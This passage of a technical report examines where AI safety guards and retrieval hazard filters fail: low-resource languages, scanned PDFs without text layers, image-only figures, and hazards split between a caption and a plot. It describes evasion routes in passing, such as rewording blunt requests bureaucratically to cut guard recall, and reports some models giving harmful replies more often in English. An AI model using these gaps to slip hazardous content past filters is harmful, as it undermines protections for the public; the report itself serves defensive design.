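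A modest amount of multilingual training can help with languages outside the training set, but it doesn't always close the gap with the training languages. Bramhecha and colleagues tested IndicGuard on six South Asian languages it had not been trained on. Its F1 on prompts ranged from 0.75 in Konkani to 0.84 in Nepali, compared with an average of 0.88 in the training languages.

This explanation doesn't fit HaloGuard, which had training data in Hindi and Thai. Poor translation doesn't seem to explain its Hindi results either. Kumar and colleagues' annotators gave Hindi the highest translation score of all 16 languages, at 84.7 out of 100. The model that produced the Hindi training text also translated the test portion of WildGuardMix, and GPT-4o rated only 28 of the 1,725 Hindi replies as bad translations. The figure for Chinese was 174, even though HaloGuard's F1 is 19 points higher in Chinese.

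Another possible cause is the way models split text into tokens. A model has a fixed list of tokens, mostly letter sequences common in its training text. An English word is often a single token, while a word in a less common script may take several, each with little meaning of its own. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), a study of security risks in English and Korean, found that models' Korean replies had fewer characters than their English replies but more tokens.

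Extra tokens can also leave more of a long text unread by the classifier. HaloGuard was trained on inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, and it scores only one stretch at the start and another at the end of longer replies. If a language needs twice as many tokens for the same content, those stretches cover half as much of it and the unread middle grows. None of these studies isolated the effect of token count on missed harmful text. An unfamiliar script can't explain all the misses, since HaloGuard does well in Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

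The guard may also fail to connect a technical term in another language with the hazard it learned about in English. Specialist terms are rare in general training text and rarer still in languages with less of it. Such failures would affect a hazard filter more than a general guard, because the danger in a technical document often lies in a few specific terms and quantities. Foreign-language papers often contain English terms or an English abstract, which an English filter may recognise, but some guards perform badly on mixed text. Kumar and colleagues found that MD-Judge's F1 fell from 91 on English prompts to 50 on prompts that combine several languages, while PolyGuard-Qwen's fell from 94 to 89 and Llama Guard 3's stayed at 80.

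### When models are less safe in English

In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 61 model configurations, each a model with particular sampling settings, on MultiJail in ten languages and ran every prompt ten times. The pattern was reversed in 22 configurations, which gave more harmful replies in English than in low-resource languages.

Their method, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where it separates a student's ability from the difficulty of a question. Here the models are the students and a safe reply is a correct answer. The probability of a safe reply is:

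P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ turns any number into a probability. The model's general safety is θ, and δ adjusts it for the language. The prompt's difficulty in English is β, the general difficulty added by the language is γ, and any further difficulty this prompt has in this language is τ. The parameter α measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. In English, δ, γ and τ are zero. The equation lets Zhang and colleagues tell whether a language makes prompts harder in general or only makes a specific prompt harder.

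The 22 configurations include all 16 from xAI's Grok family, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. The Grok configurations gave harmful replies to 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. Only 2.2% of Grok's replies showed a failure to understand the prompt, so misunderstanding explains little of this difference. The reversal also appeared on a second benchmark, XSafety, in 22 of 53 configurations, including eight from the GPT family. Many configurations are the same model with different settings, so there are far fewer than 22 separate models. Even so, this is good evidence that models aren't always less safe in lower-resource languages.

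However, the study measures whether a model refuses a request, while a hazard filter has to recognise dangerous content in a text. A model may recognise a harmful request and answer it anyway, as the Grok models often seem to do in English. Poor understanding can also make a chatbot look safer. If it can't follow a request in Bengali, it is unlikely to give a useful harmful answer, so the test counts its reply as safe. But a filter that can't follow a harmful page in Bengali is likely to give it a low score and let it through. A model can therefore do better on the refusal test in low-resource languages and still be worse at filtering them.

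In Zhang and colleagues' results, the prompts with the largest language-specific difficulty (τ) were mostly about physical harms such as theft and weapons, and mostly in lower-resource languages. They cite earlier research in which models matched physical concepts across languages less reliably than abstract ones. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, although a few severe mistranslations caused some of the most extreme values. A filter for weapons knowledge may therefore have larger language gaps than a general safety benchmark suggests, though this would need a direct test.

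### Security prompts in English and Korean

Lee and colleagues, from Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute, tested topics closer to those a hazard filter covers. Their benchmark, ROK-FORTRESS, has 1,235 tasks, 389 of them on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Expert testers wrote the prompts in English, and native speakers translated them into Korean. For some tasks the team also replaced American places and institutions with Korean ones, to separate the effect of language from that of setting. Each task has its own list of yes-or-no questions about harmful details in the reply.

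On a 100-point harm scale, replies across 14 models scored about 10 points lower in Korean than in English, and 7.9 points lower on the weapons tasks. Part of the cause was the wording of the prompts, which the testers had refined against mainly American models. When the team reduced every prompt to a plain request of one or two sentences, models complied only 0.9 points less often in Korean on average. The closed models still complied 4.5 points less often in Korean, but the five open models with no Korean specialisation complied 6.0 points more often.

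Like the MultiJail results, these figures measure how models respond to requests. The team's work on its judges is more relevant to filters, because the judges are language models that decide whether a text contains a particular harmful detail, which is close to what a hazard classifier does. The team compared 24 judge configurations with human experts and tried every possible panel of three. The panel that did best on the original English replies had an F1 of 0.882 on them and 0.754 on the replies to prompts with both Korean language and a Korean setting. Another panel reached 0.855 on those Korean replies.

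The drop of 13 points probably overstates the loss. The best English score among 2,024 panels is partly luck, and some of that advantage would disappear on any new set. But the other panel scored better, so the Korean text wasn't impossible to judge. A developer who selects a classifier only on English data may pick the wrong one for other languages.

Weapons were also the hardest of the four subjects for the judges. The best single judge had an F1 of 0.807 on weapons, compared with 0.891 on political violence. Claude Opus 4.5, the most accurate single judge overall, gave usable verdicts on only 77.4% of the items because it refused to assess the rest. A filter built on such a model would need a rule for documents the model refuses to assess, just as it needs one for unreadable files.

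### From translated chats to foreign-language papers

Translated chat prompts are weak evidence of how a filter would handle a scientific paper in another language. WildGuardMix consists of chatbot conversations, and its most common harms are non-violent crime and hate. A paper is much longer, contains more specialist terms and rarely shows harmful intent. A translation also tends to keep the structure and examples of its English original, so it may be easier for a guard trained in English to classify than text by a native writer.

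In these tests, the guard also receives the user's request with the reply. A guard can do well on such pairs by judging mostly the request, as the HarmURLBench results showed. Lenin and colleagues found the same problem in an early version of their English guard. They tested it on 332 pairs of replies, each with one harmful and one safe reply to the same prompt. It flagged only the harmful reply in 13.9% of the pairs, both replies in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%. Further training reduced the problem but didn't remove it. A retrieved page may come with an innocent request, so even the English miss rate of 4.6% may greatly understate how often the guard would miss harmful documents. Lenin and colleagues say retrieved documents are outside their guard's scope.

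In BabelSafe, Zhao and colleagues rewrote blunt harmful requests as professional or bureaucratic enquiries in the same language. Recall fell from 0.44 to 0.04 for Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, from 0.34 to 0.03 for Llama Guard 3 and from 0.67 to 0.21 for PolyGuard-Qwen. These drops are larger than HaloGuard's gap between English and Hindi. Many of BabelSafe's rules come from AI regulations that general guards never trained on, which may explain the low recall on the blunt requests, but the rewritten requests broke the same rules. Technical papers have a similarly neutral style, so a filter may miss harmful ones in any language, and a foreign language could lower recall further.

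The effect of the language gaps depends on how often search agents, models that run their own searches, query or read in languages other than English. None of these studies measured that. If 5% of the hazardous pages an agent opens were in Hindi and the rest in English, HaloGuard's miss rates would give an overall miss rate of 5.5%, and the Hindi pages would account for a fifth of the misses. For a user who writes in Hindi and gets mostly Hindi results, the miss rate would be close to 22%. A developer could find the real shares by logging the language of every page its agents open, with a separate count for pages opened after the filter has blocked an earlier result.

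## Scanned PDFs read as page images

A scanned report in plain English can be harder for a text filter than a web page in Hindi, because the filter may receive an empty string from the scan and have no text to score. A model that accepts images can still read the scan. The size of this gap depends on what the PDF contains and how the service passes it to the model.

### Text layers and page images

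An HTML page stores its text mostly in reading order, but a PDF is a list of commands that place characters, draw lines and paint images, as Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* (2025) explains. These characters form the text layer. A plain scan has no text layer, only page images, so without accurate OCR its content stays "effectively invisible to text-only models", as *PubMed-OCR* (2026) notes.

Many files have both a text layer and page images, and the two may not match. Scanning software often runs OCR and stores the result as invisible text behind the image so that people can search the file. That text keeps the errors of the original OCR software, which may be twenty years old, while a current model can read the image directly. A file exported from a word processor can also have gaps in its text layer, for instance where the writer pasted in a table as a picture. The PDF Association, the format's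 industry body, notes that PDFs can also contain tags, metadata, annotations and embedded files. A program that copies only the running text misses all of these.

### How a fetched PDF reaches Claude

Claude models can open web addresses, including PDFs, with Anthropic's web fetch tool. According to Anthropic's *網頁擷取工具*, a newer page in Chinese, the service handles a fetched PDF in the same way as one the user attaches. For attached PDFs, the system converts every page into an image and supplies the extracted text alongside it, according to Anthropic's *PDF support*. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, an older English page, mentions only automatic text extraction for PDFs, which wrongly suggests that Claude never sees the page images.

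The table follows a plain scan through these steps. The right-hand column is inference and assumes a hypothetical filter that scores only text.

| Step in Anthropic's documentation | What a text-only filter would get |
|---|---|
| Claude chooses an address that has already appeared in the conversation | The address and perhaps a search snippet |
| The service downloads the PDF and returns it as encoded file data | A file that it must convert before scoring |
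| The system extracts the text of each page | An empty string |
| The system converts each page into an image and gives it to Claude | Nothing it can score |
| Claude answers, using the text and the images | The report's content for the first time, if the filter also checks replies |

If the scan has an old OCR layer, the filter would score the faulty text in that layer. Claude would get the same text with the page image, and could use one to correct the other.

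Some settings with no obvious connection to safety also change what the model can read. On Amazon's Bedrock platform, one interface gives Claude only a PDF's extracted text unless the developer turns on citations. Claude then also gets the page images, and a three-page PDF takes about 7,000 tokens instead of 1,000. A developer who wanted only source references would also make every scan readable. The web fetch tool lets developers limit how many tokens of a page enter the context, but the limit doesn't apply to PDFs. A filter that reads only up to that limit would therefore cover all the text Claude gets from a web page, but perhaps not all of a long PDF.

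Other large providers work similarly. OpenAI's *File inputs* says that models with vision get the text and page images of a PDF, but only the text of a Word file. The default image detail is low for older models and high from GPT-5.6 onwards, so upgrading the model may make small print readable without any change to the filter. Google's Gemini models read PDF pages as images and, since Gemini 3, also receive the embedded text.

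OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies' models, runs OCR on PDFs for models that can't process them directly. It forwards all the extracted text and at most eight images. A filter placed after OCR could score exactly the text the model gets, but the images would still need a separate check.

### How many PDFs lack usable text

Hugging Face labelled a sample of PDFs by hand to decide which needed OCR. It was needed for 144 of 1,388 complete files (10%) and 83 of 232 files (36%) that the web archive Common Crawl had cut off, mostly for being too large. Scans are large files, which probably explains part of the difference. In one 2023 crawl, 25.6% of PDFs were incomplete. Weighting the two rates by that share suggests that about 17% of PDFs in the crawl needed OCR, if the labelled files were typical.

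An earlier study found that a much higher share of PDFs needed OCR. Turski, Stanislawek and colleagues (2023), in *CCpdf*, labelled 967 PDFs from the web and judged that only 48.7% were born digital (created on a computer) and needed no OCR. Another 33.2% were born digital but did need it. The studies probably differ because Hugging Face asked whether a program could extract the text directly, while Turski and colleagues seem to have counted a file as needing OCR even if only a background logo contained text. The stricter standard is safer for a hazard filter because a single table pasted in as an image could contain the dangerous detail, but it sends about half of all PDFs to OCR.

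Neither figure measures how much text is affected. *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text* (Foppiano, 2026) studied 7.9 million PDFs from Common Crawl and found that 3% of the documents with text held half of all the tokens. Common Crawl's old size limit had truncated 23% of the files, which contained 63% of the text. Two common programs for reading text layers recovered only 1.4% and 11.4% of that text from the truncated copies. A filter with a similar download limit would have the same problem if the model then received the whole file.

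PDFs make up only about 0.6% of the files in Common Crawl, but they include many of the reports, manuals and government papers that a model would open to answer a technical question. Scans are probably more common among older technical reports, which predate digital publishing, so the web-wide average may understate the problem.

Automatically sorting PDFs by whether they need OCR introduces errors. Hugging Face trained a small classifier to do this, using features of the whole document and of eight randomly chosen pages. It reached an F1 of 0.71 for the files that needed OCR, and the team then lowered the classifier's threshold to catch more of them. Sampling pages works for building a training dataset, but a hazard filter that relies on it could easily miss a scanned appendix. If 5 pages of a 100-page report are scans, eight random pages will include none of them about 65% of the time.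 Checking every page for usable text avoids this problem.

### How accurately OCR reads difficult pages

In *olmOCR 2*, Poznanski, Soldaini and Lo (2025) compared OCR systems on olmOCR-Bench, an English-language benchmark from the Allen Institute for AI. Each page has pass-or-fail tests, such as whether a given phrase appears exactly or one sentence comes before another. The table shows the percentage of tests that each of five systems passed. The basic check tests only for long repetitions and characters from the wrong language.

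| OCR system | Basic check | Multi-column pages | Long text in small print | Old scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral OCR API | 99.4 | 71.3 | 77.1 | 29.3 |
| DeepSeek-OCR | 99.8 | 66.4 | 79.4 | 33.3 |
| PaddleOCR-VL | 98.5 | 79.9 | 85.7 | 37.8 |
| olmOCR 2 | 99.7 | 83.7 | 81.9 | 47.7 |
| Chandra OCR | 99.9 | 81.2 | 92.3 | 50.4 |

One incorrect letter in a phrase can fail a test, so a pass rate of 48% doesn't mean that half the words are wrong. But even systems that fail most tests on old scans produce output that nearly always passes the basic check, so a filter that blocks only obviously garbled text would let most of these faulty readings through.

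OCR of old scans has also improved slowly. Between the first version of olmOCR in February 2025 and the second in October, the pass rate rose from 67.6% to 83.7% on multi-column pages, but only from 38.6% to 47.7% on old scans. Systems released since then may well do better.

Handwriting is not a separate category in the benchmark. Poznanski, Borchardt and colleagues (2025) trained the first version of olmOCR on 260,000 pages that included handwritten text and poor scans, but this doesn't guarantee an accurate reading. Hugging Face found that its OCR model, RolmOCR, wrote several fluent paragraphs about social networks for a page that was blank except for decorative handwriting. Such invented text appeared on about 0.1% of pages, mainly those that were blank or mostly graphics.

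Non-Latin scripts are a larger gap in the evidence, since olmOCR-Bench covers only English. According to Hugging Face, just 44% of the 475 million documents in the finished collection are in English. *Fast Search with Poor OCR* (2019) studied a document archive in German, Polish, English and some Hebrew, and reports that about 60% of the outputs from Tesseract, a widely used free OCR program, were within two character edits of the correct text. That figure combines all the languages, so it doesn't show how well Tesseract read Hebrew.

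### What OCR errors do to a classifier

The usual measure of OCR quality is the character error rate, which *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs in Question Answering on Multilingual Noisy OCR Data* (2025) calculates from the smallest number of edits that would correct the text:

character error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / characters in the correct text

Early research suggested that classifiers tolerate many such errors. *Training and Prediction Data Discrepancies* (2018) reviews a 2007 experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, who added simulated spelling and speech-recognition errors to text and found little or no loss of accuracy even at 40% noise. They used simple statistical classifiers, which can use hundreds of words to recognise that an article is about football, and many of those words will survive the errors.

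*Evaluating BERT-based Scientific Relation Classifiers for Scholarly Knowledge Graph Construction* (2023) later found larger losses on a finer-grained task, in which language-model classifiers trained on clean text had to identify how two scientific concepts in a passage were related. Light OCR noise made little difference for most types of relation, but heavy noise reduced F1 much more. The loss was greatest for comparisons, part-whole relations and "is a kind of" relations, and smaller for statements about what a method is used for.

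Both studies report accuracy or F1, so they don't show how much recall a hazard classifier would lose. Hazard detection is probably more like the second task than the first, because the danger often depends on a few terms and quantities. If 5% of characters are wrong and errors are independent, a five-letter word has a 0.95⁵, or 77%, chance of being read correctly, while a twelve-letter technical term has a 0.95¹², or 54%, chance.

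The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* sent a document to the classifier only if it contained at least two listed terms. If a page contains exactly two listed terms, once each, and the blocklist requires exact matches, errors in reading the page reduce the chance of catching it from 100% to 29%. If each term appears three times, the chance is 82%. Short passages are therefore affected most. Real errors cluster on faded or stained parts of a page, so the loss may be larger or smaller than this calculation suggests.

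### Three ways to screen a scan

The simplest remedy is to run OCR on every page without a reliable text layer and filter the result. An existing text classifier can do the filtering, although OCR adds a cost for each page. The filter misses any text that the OCR misses, and *Fast Search with Poor OCR* found an image too dark for the program to recognise any words. The gap remains if the main model reads the page better than the OCR program does, which is likely when a developer pairs a cheap OCR program with a strong model. Giving the main model only the OCR text would close the gap, but the model could then no longer use charts or layout.

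A second option is to show the page image to a multimodal guard, a safety classifier that accepts pictures. The guard doesn't need a transcript and may also recognise hazards that appear in a picture but not in its text. However, it must read dense technical print, and if it shrinks the page, it may lose small letters that the main model can read. Poznanski, Soldaini and Lo increased the longest side of their page images from 1,024 to 1,288 pixels and report that larger images seem to give slightly better results across many models. The guard should therefore get each page at the main model's resolution or higher. Even then, it may give a page a low hazard score if the hazardous passage takes up only a small part of it.

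The third remedy is to have the main model transcribe the page. The filter scores the transcript, and the system continues only if the transcript passes. This removes most of the difference in reading ability, because the same model reads the page for filtering and for answering. The transcription should run separately from the conversation, or a hazardous page will already be in the model's context when the filter blocks it.

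A transcript can still be incomplete or wrong, because the model may summarise a passage, skip a faint footnote, invent text or refuse to copy dangerous material. Hugging Face had to discard RolmOCR pages that ran out of space or got stuck repeating text, and a hazard filter would need to treat such pages as unread. If the system later gives the model the original image along with the approved transcript, the model can see whatever the transcript left out. The system should therefore give the model only the transcript unless a separate check has cleared the image.

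For scans made up mostly of text, the third remedy with this restriction looks strongest. A developer could also compare the transcript with the output of an independent OCR program and hold back pages where the two differ greatly. This would catch many invented or missing passages, but not those that both systems overlook. Blocking every PDF without a usable text layer is safer still, but it would exclude about a tenth of complete PDFs by Hugging Face's count, and nearly all of those are presumably harmless.

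### When the danger depends on the request

All three remedies can be applied to a page without knowing the user's request. Oaphy, Xiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *COMIC* that, for images containing text, the page alone is often the wrong unit to assess. A request to extract, summarise or translate and the image as a whole can each look harmless, but the combination is unsafe when the request applies to a harmful passage in one part of the image.

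Their system, COMIC, first identifies the operation the user wants and the part of the image it concerns. It uses OCR and an object detector to find possible targets, then scores each pairing of operation and target. If several targets fit the request, COMIC blocks the request when any plausible target is unsafe. It also blocks requests when the OCR is too noisy or the target remains unclear, so it will sometimes reject harmless scans of poor quality. Oaphy and colleagues tested COMIC on images designed to defeat safety measures, so its error rates on ordinary scanned reports could be quite different.

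The same distinction applies to a scanned German report. If the user asks for its title and date, the model's answer reveals little. If the user asks for an English translation of the methods section from the same page, the answer gives them details they may not have been able to read.

A scan may stay in the context while the user asks for something else, so a retrieval hazard filter would have to check the page again at each turn or score it against the most dangerous plausible request. Taking the request into account can also make a filter less sensitive, as when a neutral request to summarise made Llama Guard flag fewer of the HarmURLBench pages. A cautious design would therefore let a request raise a page's risk score but never lower it, though this would block some harmless questions about hazardous reports.

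## Figures, diagrams and laboratory images

OCR can recover the words on a scanned page, but a figure conveys much of its information without words, for example through the heights of points in a plot or the order of arrows in a flow chart. A transcript may contain only a few axis labels, so a text classifier is unlikely to flag the figure. Screening figures therefore requires a guard that accepts images. Several exist, but their developers mostly trained and tested them on nudity, violence, weapons and hateful memes.

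### An image-only test

*SingGuard* (2026), by a team at the Chinese company Ant Group, compares 15 models at judging pictures that have no accompanying text. A hazard filter would face the same task if a search agent opened an image file.

The test uses six sets of pictures. UnsafeBench covers many kinds of unsafe image, a second set contains pornography, and Facebook's Hateful Memes contains pictures with short texts printed on them. The other three show weapons, crime scenes and violence, and the team took some of these from general photo collections. The table gives F1 scores for six of the models. GPT-5.1 is a general-purpose OpenAI model used here as a guard, and *GuardReasoner-VL* (Liu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) introduced the guard of the same name.

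| Model | UnsafeBench | Pornography | Hateful memes | Weapons | Crime scenes | Violence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 0.432 | 0.828 | 0.650 | 0.0025 | 0.719 | 0.188 | 0.470 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.485 | 0.849 | 0.674 | 0.663 | 0.615 | 0.672 | 0.660 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 0.532 | 0.727 | 0.821 | 0.763 | 0.667 | 0.739 | 0.708 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.543 | 0.863 | 0.878 | 0.868 | 0.840 | 0.877 | 0.811 |
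| GuardReasoner-VL | 0.842 | 0.869 | 0.868 | 0.903 | 0.809 | 0.852 | 0.857 |
| SingGuard-4B | 0.800 | 0.919 | 0.850 | 0.977 | 0.939 | 1.000 | 0.914 |

Some of the middling scores may be worse than they look. If half the pictures in a set are harmful, a guard that flags every picture gets an F1 of 0.667, the same as ShieldGemma 2's score on crime scenes.

SingGuard-4B has the highest average, but its training data covered the same subjects as the test and included the training portion of UnsafeBench. The violence set also seems too easy to distinguish between the best guards, since four of the 15 models scored perfectly on it.

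### Why Llama Guard 3 Vision missed the weapons

An F1 of 0.0025 means Llama Guard 3 Vision flagged almost none of the weapon pictures, or about one in 800 if it raised no false alarms. Yet Microsoft's catalogue page, *Llama Guard 3 11B Vision*, reports that the model did well on "indiscriminate weapons" in Meta's own test and had an F1 above 0.69 in every category.

The two results can both be right. Meta's category covers content that helps someone create weapons of mass destruction, while the weapon pictures came from data for detecting weapons in photographs. A photograph of a rifle doesn't help anyone make a chemical weapon, so passing it may be correct under Meta's rules. The rules can't be the whole explanation, though, because Llama Guard 4, which has much the same categories, scored 0.663 on the same pictures.

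The lack of text probably matters too. Liu and colleagues tested guards on 3,295 images from several public collections. Llama Guard 3 Vision had an F1 of 0.0048 on these images, compared with 0.549 on a separate set of images paired with text. The researchers conclude that guards trained on such pairs struggle with images alone.

Their comparison also included twelve text-only guards, among them Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. All twelve scored zero on the images, as expected of models that can't take images as input. OpenAI's moderation service scored 0.444, and the best version of GuardReasoner-VL scored 0.709 after training on other images from the same collections.

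*ProGuard* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results on another set of images, with an F1 of zero for Llama Guard 3 Vision and 0.550 for Llama Guard 4. These results are hard to reconcile with the 0.828 that Llama Guard 3 Vision scored on pornography in Ant Group's test. Ant Group ran every model through the same interface, so a different prompt may have changed the verdicts, as the set-up seems to have changed Llama Guard 3's verdicts on web pages.

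Yu and colleagues also checked whether guards could identify the kind of harm. Llama Guard 4 chose the right category for only 7.1% of the images in one set and 4.9% in another, compared with 23% to 70% for three sets of text. A developer who wants to stop weapons knowledge but not nudity would block only pages in the weapons category. This filter would miss weapons pages that the guard put in another category, so its recall could be far lower than the F1 for "unsafe" suggests.

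### Which categories apply to images

OpenAI's guide to its moderation service, as of November 2026, lists 13 categories of harm. Six apply to images: three for self-harm, two for violence and one for sexual content. The other seven apply only to text, and they include the two closest the service has to a category for weapons knowledge. "Illicit" covers advice or instructions for illegal acts, and "illicit/violent" adds references to violence or to obtaining a weapon.

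If a developer submits an image without text, the service returns a score of 0 for every text-only category. A diagram of an illegal procedure would therefore get the same "illicit" score as a harmless photograph. The service also reports which input types each score covers, so a filter could use that field to treat the figure as unchecked, but a filter that uses only the scores would let it through.

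Developers can also request moderation scores with a model's reply. This check covers the results of tool calls, which could include search results, but it doesn't stop the model from generating the reply. The developer may still be able to withhold the reply from the user, but a retrieval hazard filter has to act before the model reads the figure. For that, the developer would have to send the figure to the separate moderation endpoint first.

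Llama Guard 4 has a more suitable category, indiscriminate weapons, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as high-yield explosives. It is one of 14 categories listed in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*. Meta says the model judges an image together with the text of a prompt and is not designed to classify images alone. The text should be in English, and Meta doesn't support using the model on images made by generative AI. A filter could supply a figure's caption as the text, but this would create the same mismatch as presenting a web page as a user's message.

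Google's ShieldGemma 2 judges images on their own, checking for sexually explicit content, violence and gore, and dangerous content. The last category could in principle include a technical diagram, but Ant Group's test measured only how the model handles photographs and memes.

### What a picture shows and what it teaches

Most image moderation is about what a picture shows. A photograph of a gun, a naked body or a wounded person may be unwelcome on a platform even if nobody learns anything from it. A hazard filter has to judge what someone could learn. In a technical source, the hazard might be a labelled diagram of a device, a flow chart of a procedure or a plot from which a reader can take the right value. None of these need look alarming, and the same style of drawing appears in thousands of harmless papers. (Drawings of molecules are a special case with a notation of their own.)

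Some guards have categories that seem to bridge this gap. Yu and colleagues' list includes biological, chemical and radioactive materials, defined as substances that can seriously harm health or the environment. A photograph of a drum with a hazard symbol would fit that definition well, but a line graph about the substance inside might not, although the graph could be much more useful to someone who wanted to misuse the substance.

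The same list has a category for medical scenes such as surgery and injuries, which may cause discomfort. A search filter that used the whole list could block clinical photographs in ordinary medical papers but let through a plot of hazardous data. Developers who reuse an image guard would need to switch off many of its categories to avoid false positives, and doing so would not improve its recall on technical figures.

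SingGuard partly addresses this problem because it takes its safety rules as part of the input. A developer could add a rule about figures that give technical detail on weapons without retraining the model. In the team's tests with changing rules, SingGuard was right 74% of the time, compared with 65% for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general vision-language model. It still got about one verdict in four wrong, and rules about weapons diagrams could be harder to apply than the ones tested.

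None of these studies measured recall on hazardous technical figures. A guard's score on weapon photographs, high or low, is not evidence of whether it would catch a hazardous diagram.

### How well models read scientific figures

A few years ago, models often couldn't interpret the figures that filters missed, but the best models now match or beat experts on some figure-reading tests.

LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks, includes FigQA, a multiple-choice test on figures from papers. *Section 6*, a set of notes on Anthropic's April 2026 system card, gives the FigQA scores of two Claude models and human experts.

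| Test-taker | FigQA without tools | FigQA with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.5% | 75.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 79.7% | 89.0% |
| Human experts | 77.0% | – |

The tools let the main model crop images and process them with Python code, so it can enlarge small labels after the guard has checked an image. Giving the guard each image at the main model's resolution, as Meta advises for Llama Guard 4, is therefore not always enough.

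*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) made the figure test more realistic, with 101 new questions and no multiple-choice answers. Each question is asked in three ways: with the figure, with the PDF of the whole paper, and with neither, so that the model has to find the paper itself. Models did best with the figure, worse with the paper and worst when they had to search. Laurent and colleagues call the models' ability to read a supplied figure impressive and attribute most of the drop to difficulty finding the right paper and the right place in it.

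This limits the danger from figures in a search, but perhaps not for long. The models they tested included Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro, and developers have since released several generations of stronger ones. A user who already knows which paper matters can also give the model its address, which removes the hardest step.

Laurent and colleagues told their experts to write questions that could be answered only from the figure, not from the main text of the paper, and reviewers checked this. A filter that scans all the main text could therefore still miss the fact that the model takes from the figure. The experts looked for such facts on purpose, so the test doesn't show how common they are.

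The Virology Capabilities Test is closer to the subjects that worry developers. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, describes it as 322 questions on practical laboratory work with viruses, many of them about experiments that went wrong. It covers methods that could be misused but leaves out openly hazardous material. The test is multimodal, and some questions need knowledge that people usually pick up at the bench, such as what a healthy culture looks like.

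Human experts average 22.1% on the test, according to Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.1 scored 58%, Mythos 5 scored 59% and Opus 5 scored 55%. In April 2026, SecureBio measured 52.0% for an early version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, higher than every expert who took the test. An earlier SecureBio post, *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, gives 33.6% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, higher than three quarters of the experts.

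These scores depend on both reading images and knowing virology. SecureBio also reports results on a text-only subset, so part of the test needs no image. A high score therefore shows that a model can be useful on questions that include laboratory images. It doesn't show how much the model gets from the images, which FigQA measures more cleanly.

Reading complex documents is still difficult for AI models. The website Agentpedia reports that Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scored 29.8% on GDP.pdf, a test that uses dense professional documents. Roboflow tried the model on 67 tasks, such as counting objects and finding defects, and its *Claude Fable 5 for Vision* (2026) disputes Anthropic's claim that the model was the best at vision tasks. Roboflow's tasks used real-world imagery, so they provide little evidence about Anthropic's more specific claim that Fable 5 can take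 precise numbers from detailed scientific figures.

Agentpedia also says that image tasks with a lot of biology can trigger Fable 5's safeguards. If so, at least one deployed system reacts to tasks with technical images. Its classifier may understand the figures or may only be reacting to biological words in the question, and this doesn't show how many hazardous figures the system would catch.

### When the caption and the figure belong together

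A plot in a baking manual shows how high four batches of dough rose over six hours, with the curves labelled only A to D. The caption reads, "Dough kept at 18, 22, 26 and 30 °C (A to D). Batch C made the best bread." The caption gives the temperatures and identifies the best batch, but only the plot shows how long each batch took to rise. A baker who has both can keep the dough at 26 °C and put it in the oven when curve C peaks.

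If hazardous instructions are split between a caption and a plot, the filter needs to score the two together. A filter that scored them separately might pass both, because neither part contains the full instructions. Blocking the page when either score is high wouldn't help for the same reason.

To train GuardReasoner-VL to find harmful content among harmless content, Liu and colleagues merged the images and texts of pairs of training examples. They labelled the result harmful if either original was harmful, and harmless otherwise. This should help with a six-panel figure in which only one panel is hazardous. But it also trains the guard to treat any combination of two harmless parts as harmless, which is wrong for the caption and the plot because they are harmful only together.

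Ant Group's team trained SingGuard on harmful aims divided between an image and a text so that each looked harmless alone. Their benchmark includes such cases. Of eight earlier benchmarks they reviewed, only MMDS covers them, and only partly. On MMDS's user requests, SingGuard-8B had an F1 of 0.985 and Llama Guard 4 had 0.373. However, the team had also trained SingGuard on other examples from MMDS, and the scores don't separate the cases where both parts look harmless from the rest.

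Like COMIC's examples, those also involve a user's request. The wording of a request can reveal what the user wants, but a caption rarely reveals what the reader intends to do.

Scoring a figure with its caption also requires an extraction step that keeps the two together. A PDF may store them separately, and a program that saves the figures as image files can lose track of which caption belongs to which figure. The paragraph that explains a figure's curves may be several pages away. A filter could collect the figure, its caption and every paragraph that mentions the figure's number, and score them as one item. An image of the whole page keeps the figure next to its caption but misses explanations on other pages.

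Few existing guards can judge such a bundle for technical hazards, so it may be more practical to have a strong vision-language model describe it in words. The description should give the labels, the order of the steps and the approximate values on a plot. A text hazard classifier can then score the description, and so can OpenAI's service, whose "illicit" categories do apply to text. As with a transcript of a scan, this should happen outside the main conversation, and the main model should get only the description.

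A description of a figure loses more than a transcript of a printed page does. The page has one correct transcript, but nobody can list everything a reader might take from a photograph of a cell culture or a plot with hundreds of points. If the main model receives only the description, it will fail some harmless questions about fine detail, but for most searches that seems better than giving it the original figure unchecked.

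## Chemical structures and genetic sequences in notation

A drawing of a molecule follows strict rules, so unlike most figures it represents one specific compound. The compound can also appear in text as a name, a formula or a string of symbols. A retrieval hazard filter may receive any of these forms and not recognise the compound, because its classifier was trained mainly on prose. In January 2026, Amazon reported testing whether its Nova 2.0 Lite model could recognise chemicals from drawings.

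### Amazon's test with drawn structures

Amazon tests its models for dangerous abilities under a policy called the Frontier Model Safety Framework. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for Nova 2.0 Lite, which accepts text, images and video. The model scored 0.71 on WMDP's 408 text-only chemistry questions, compared with 0.66 for the older Nova Premier.

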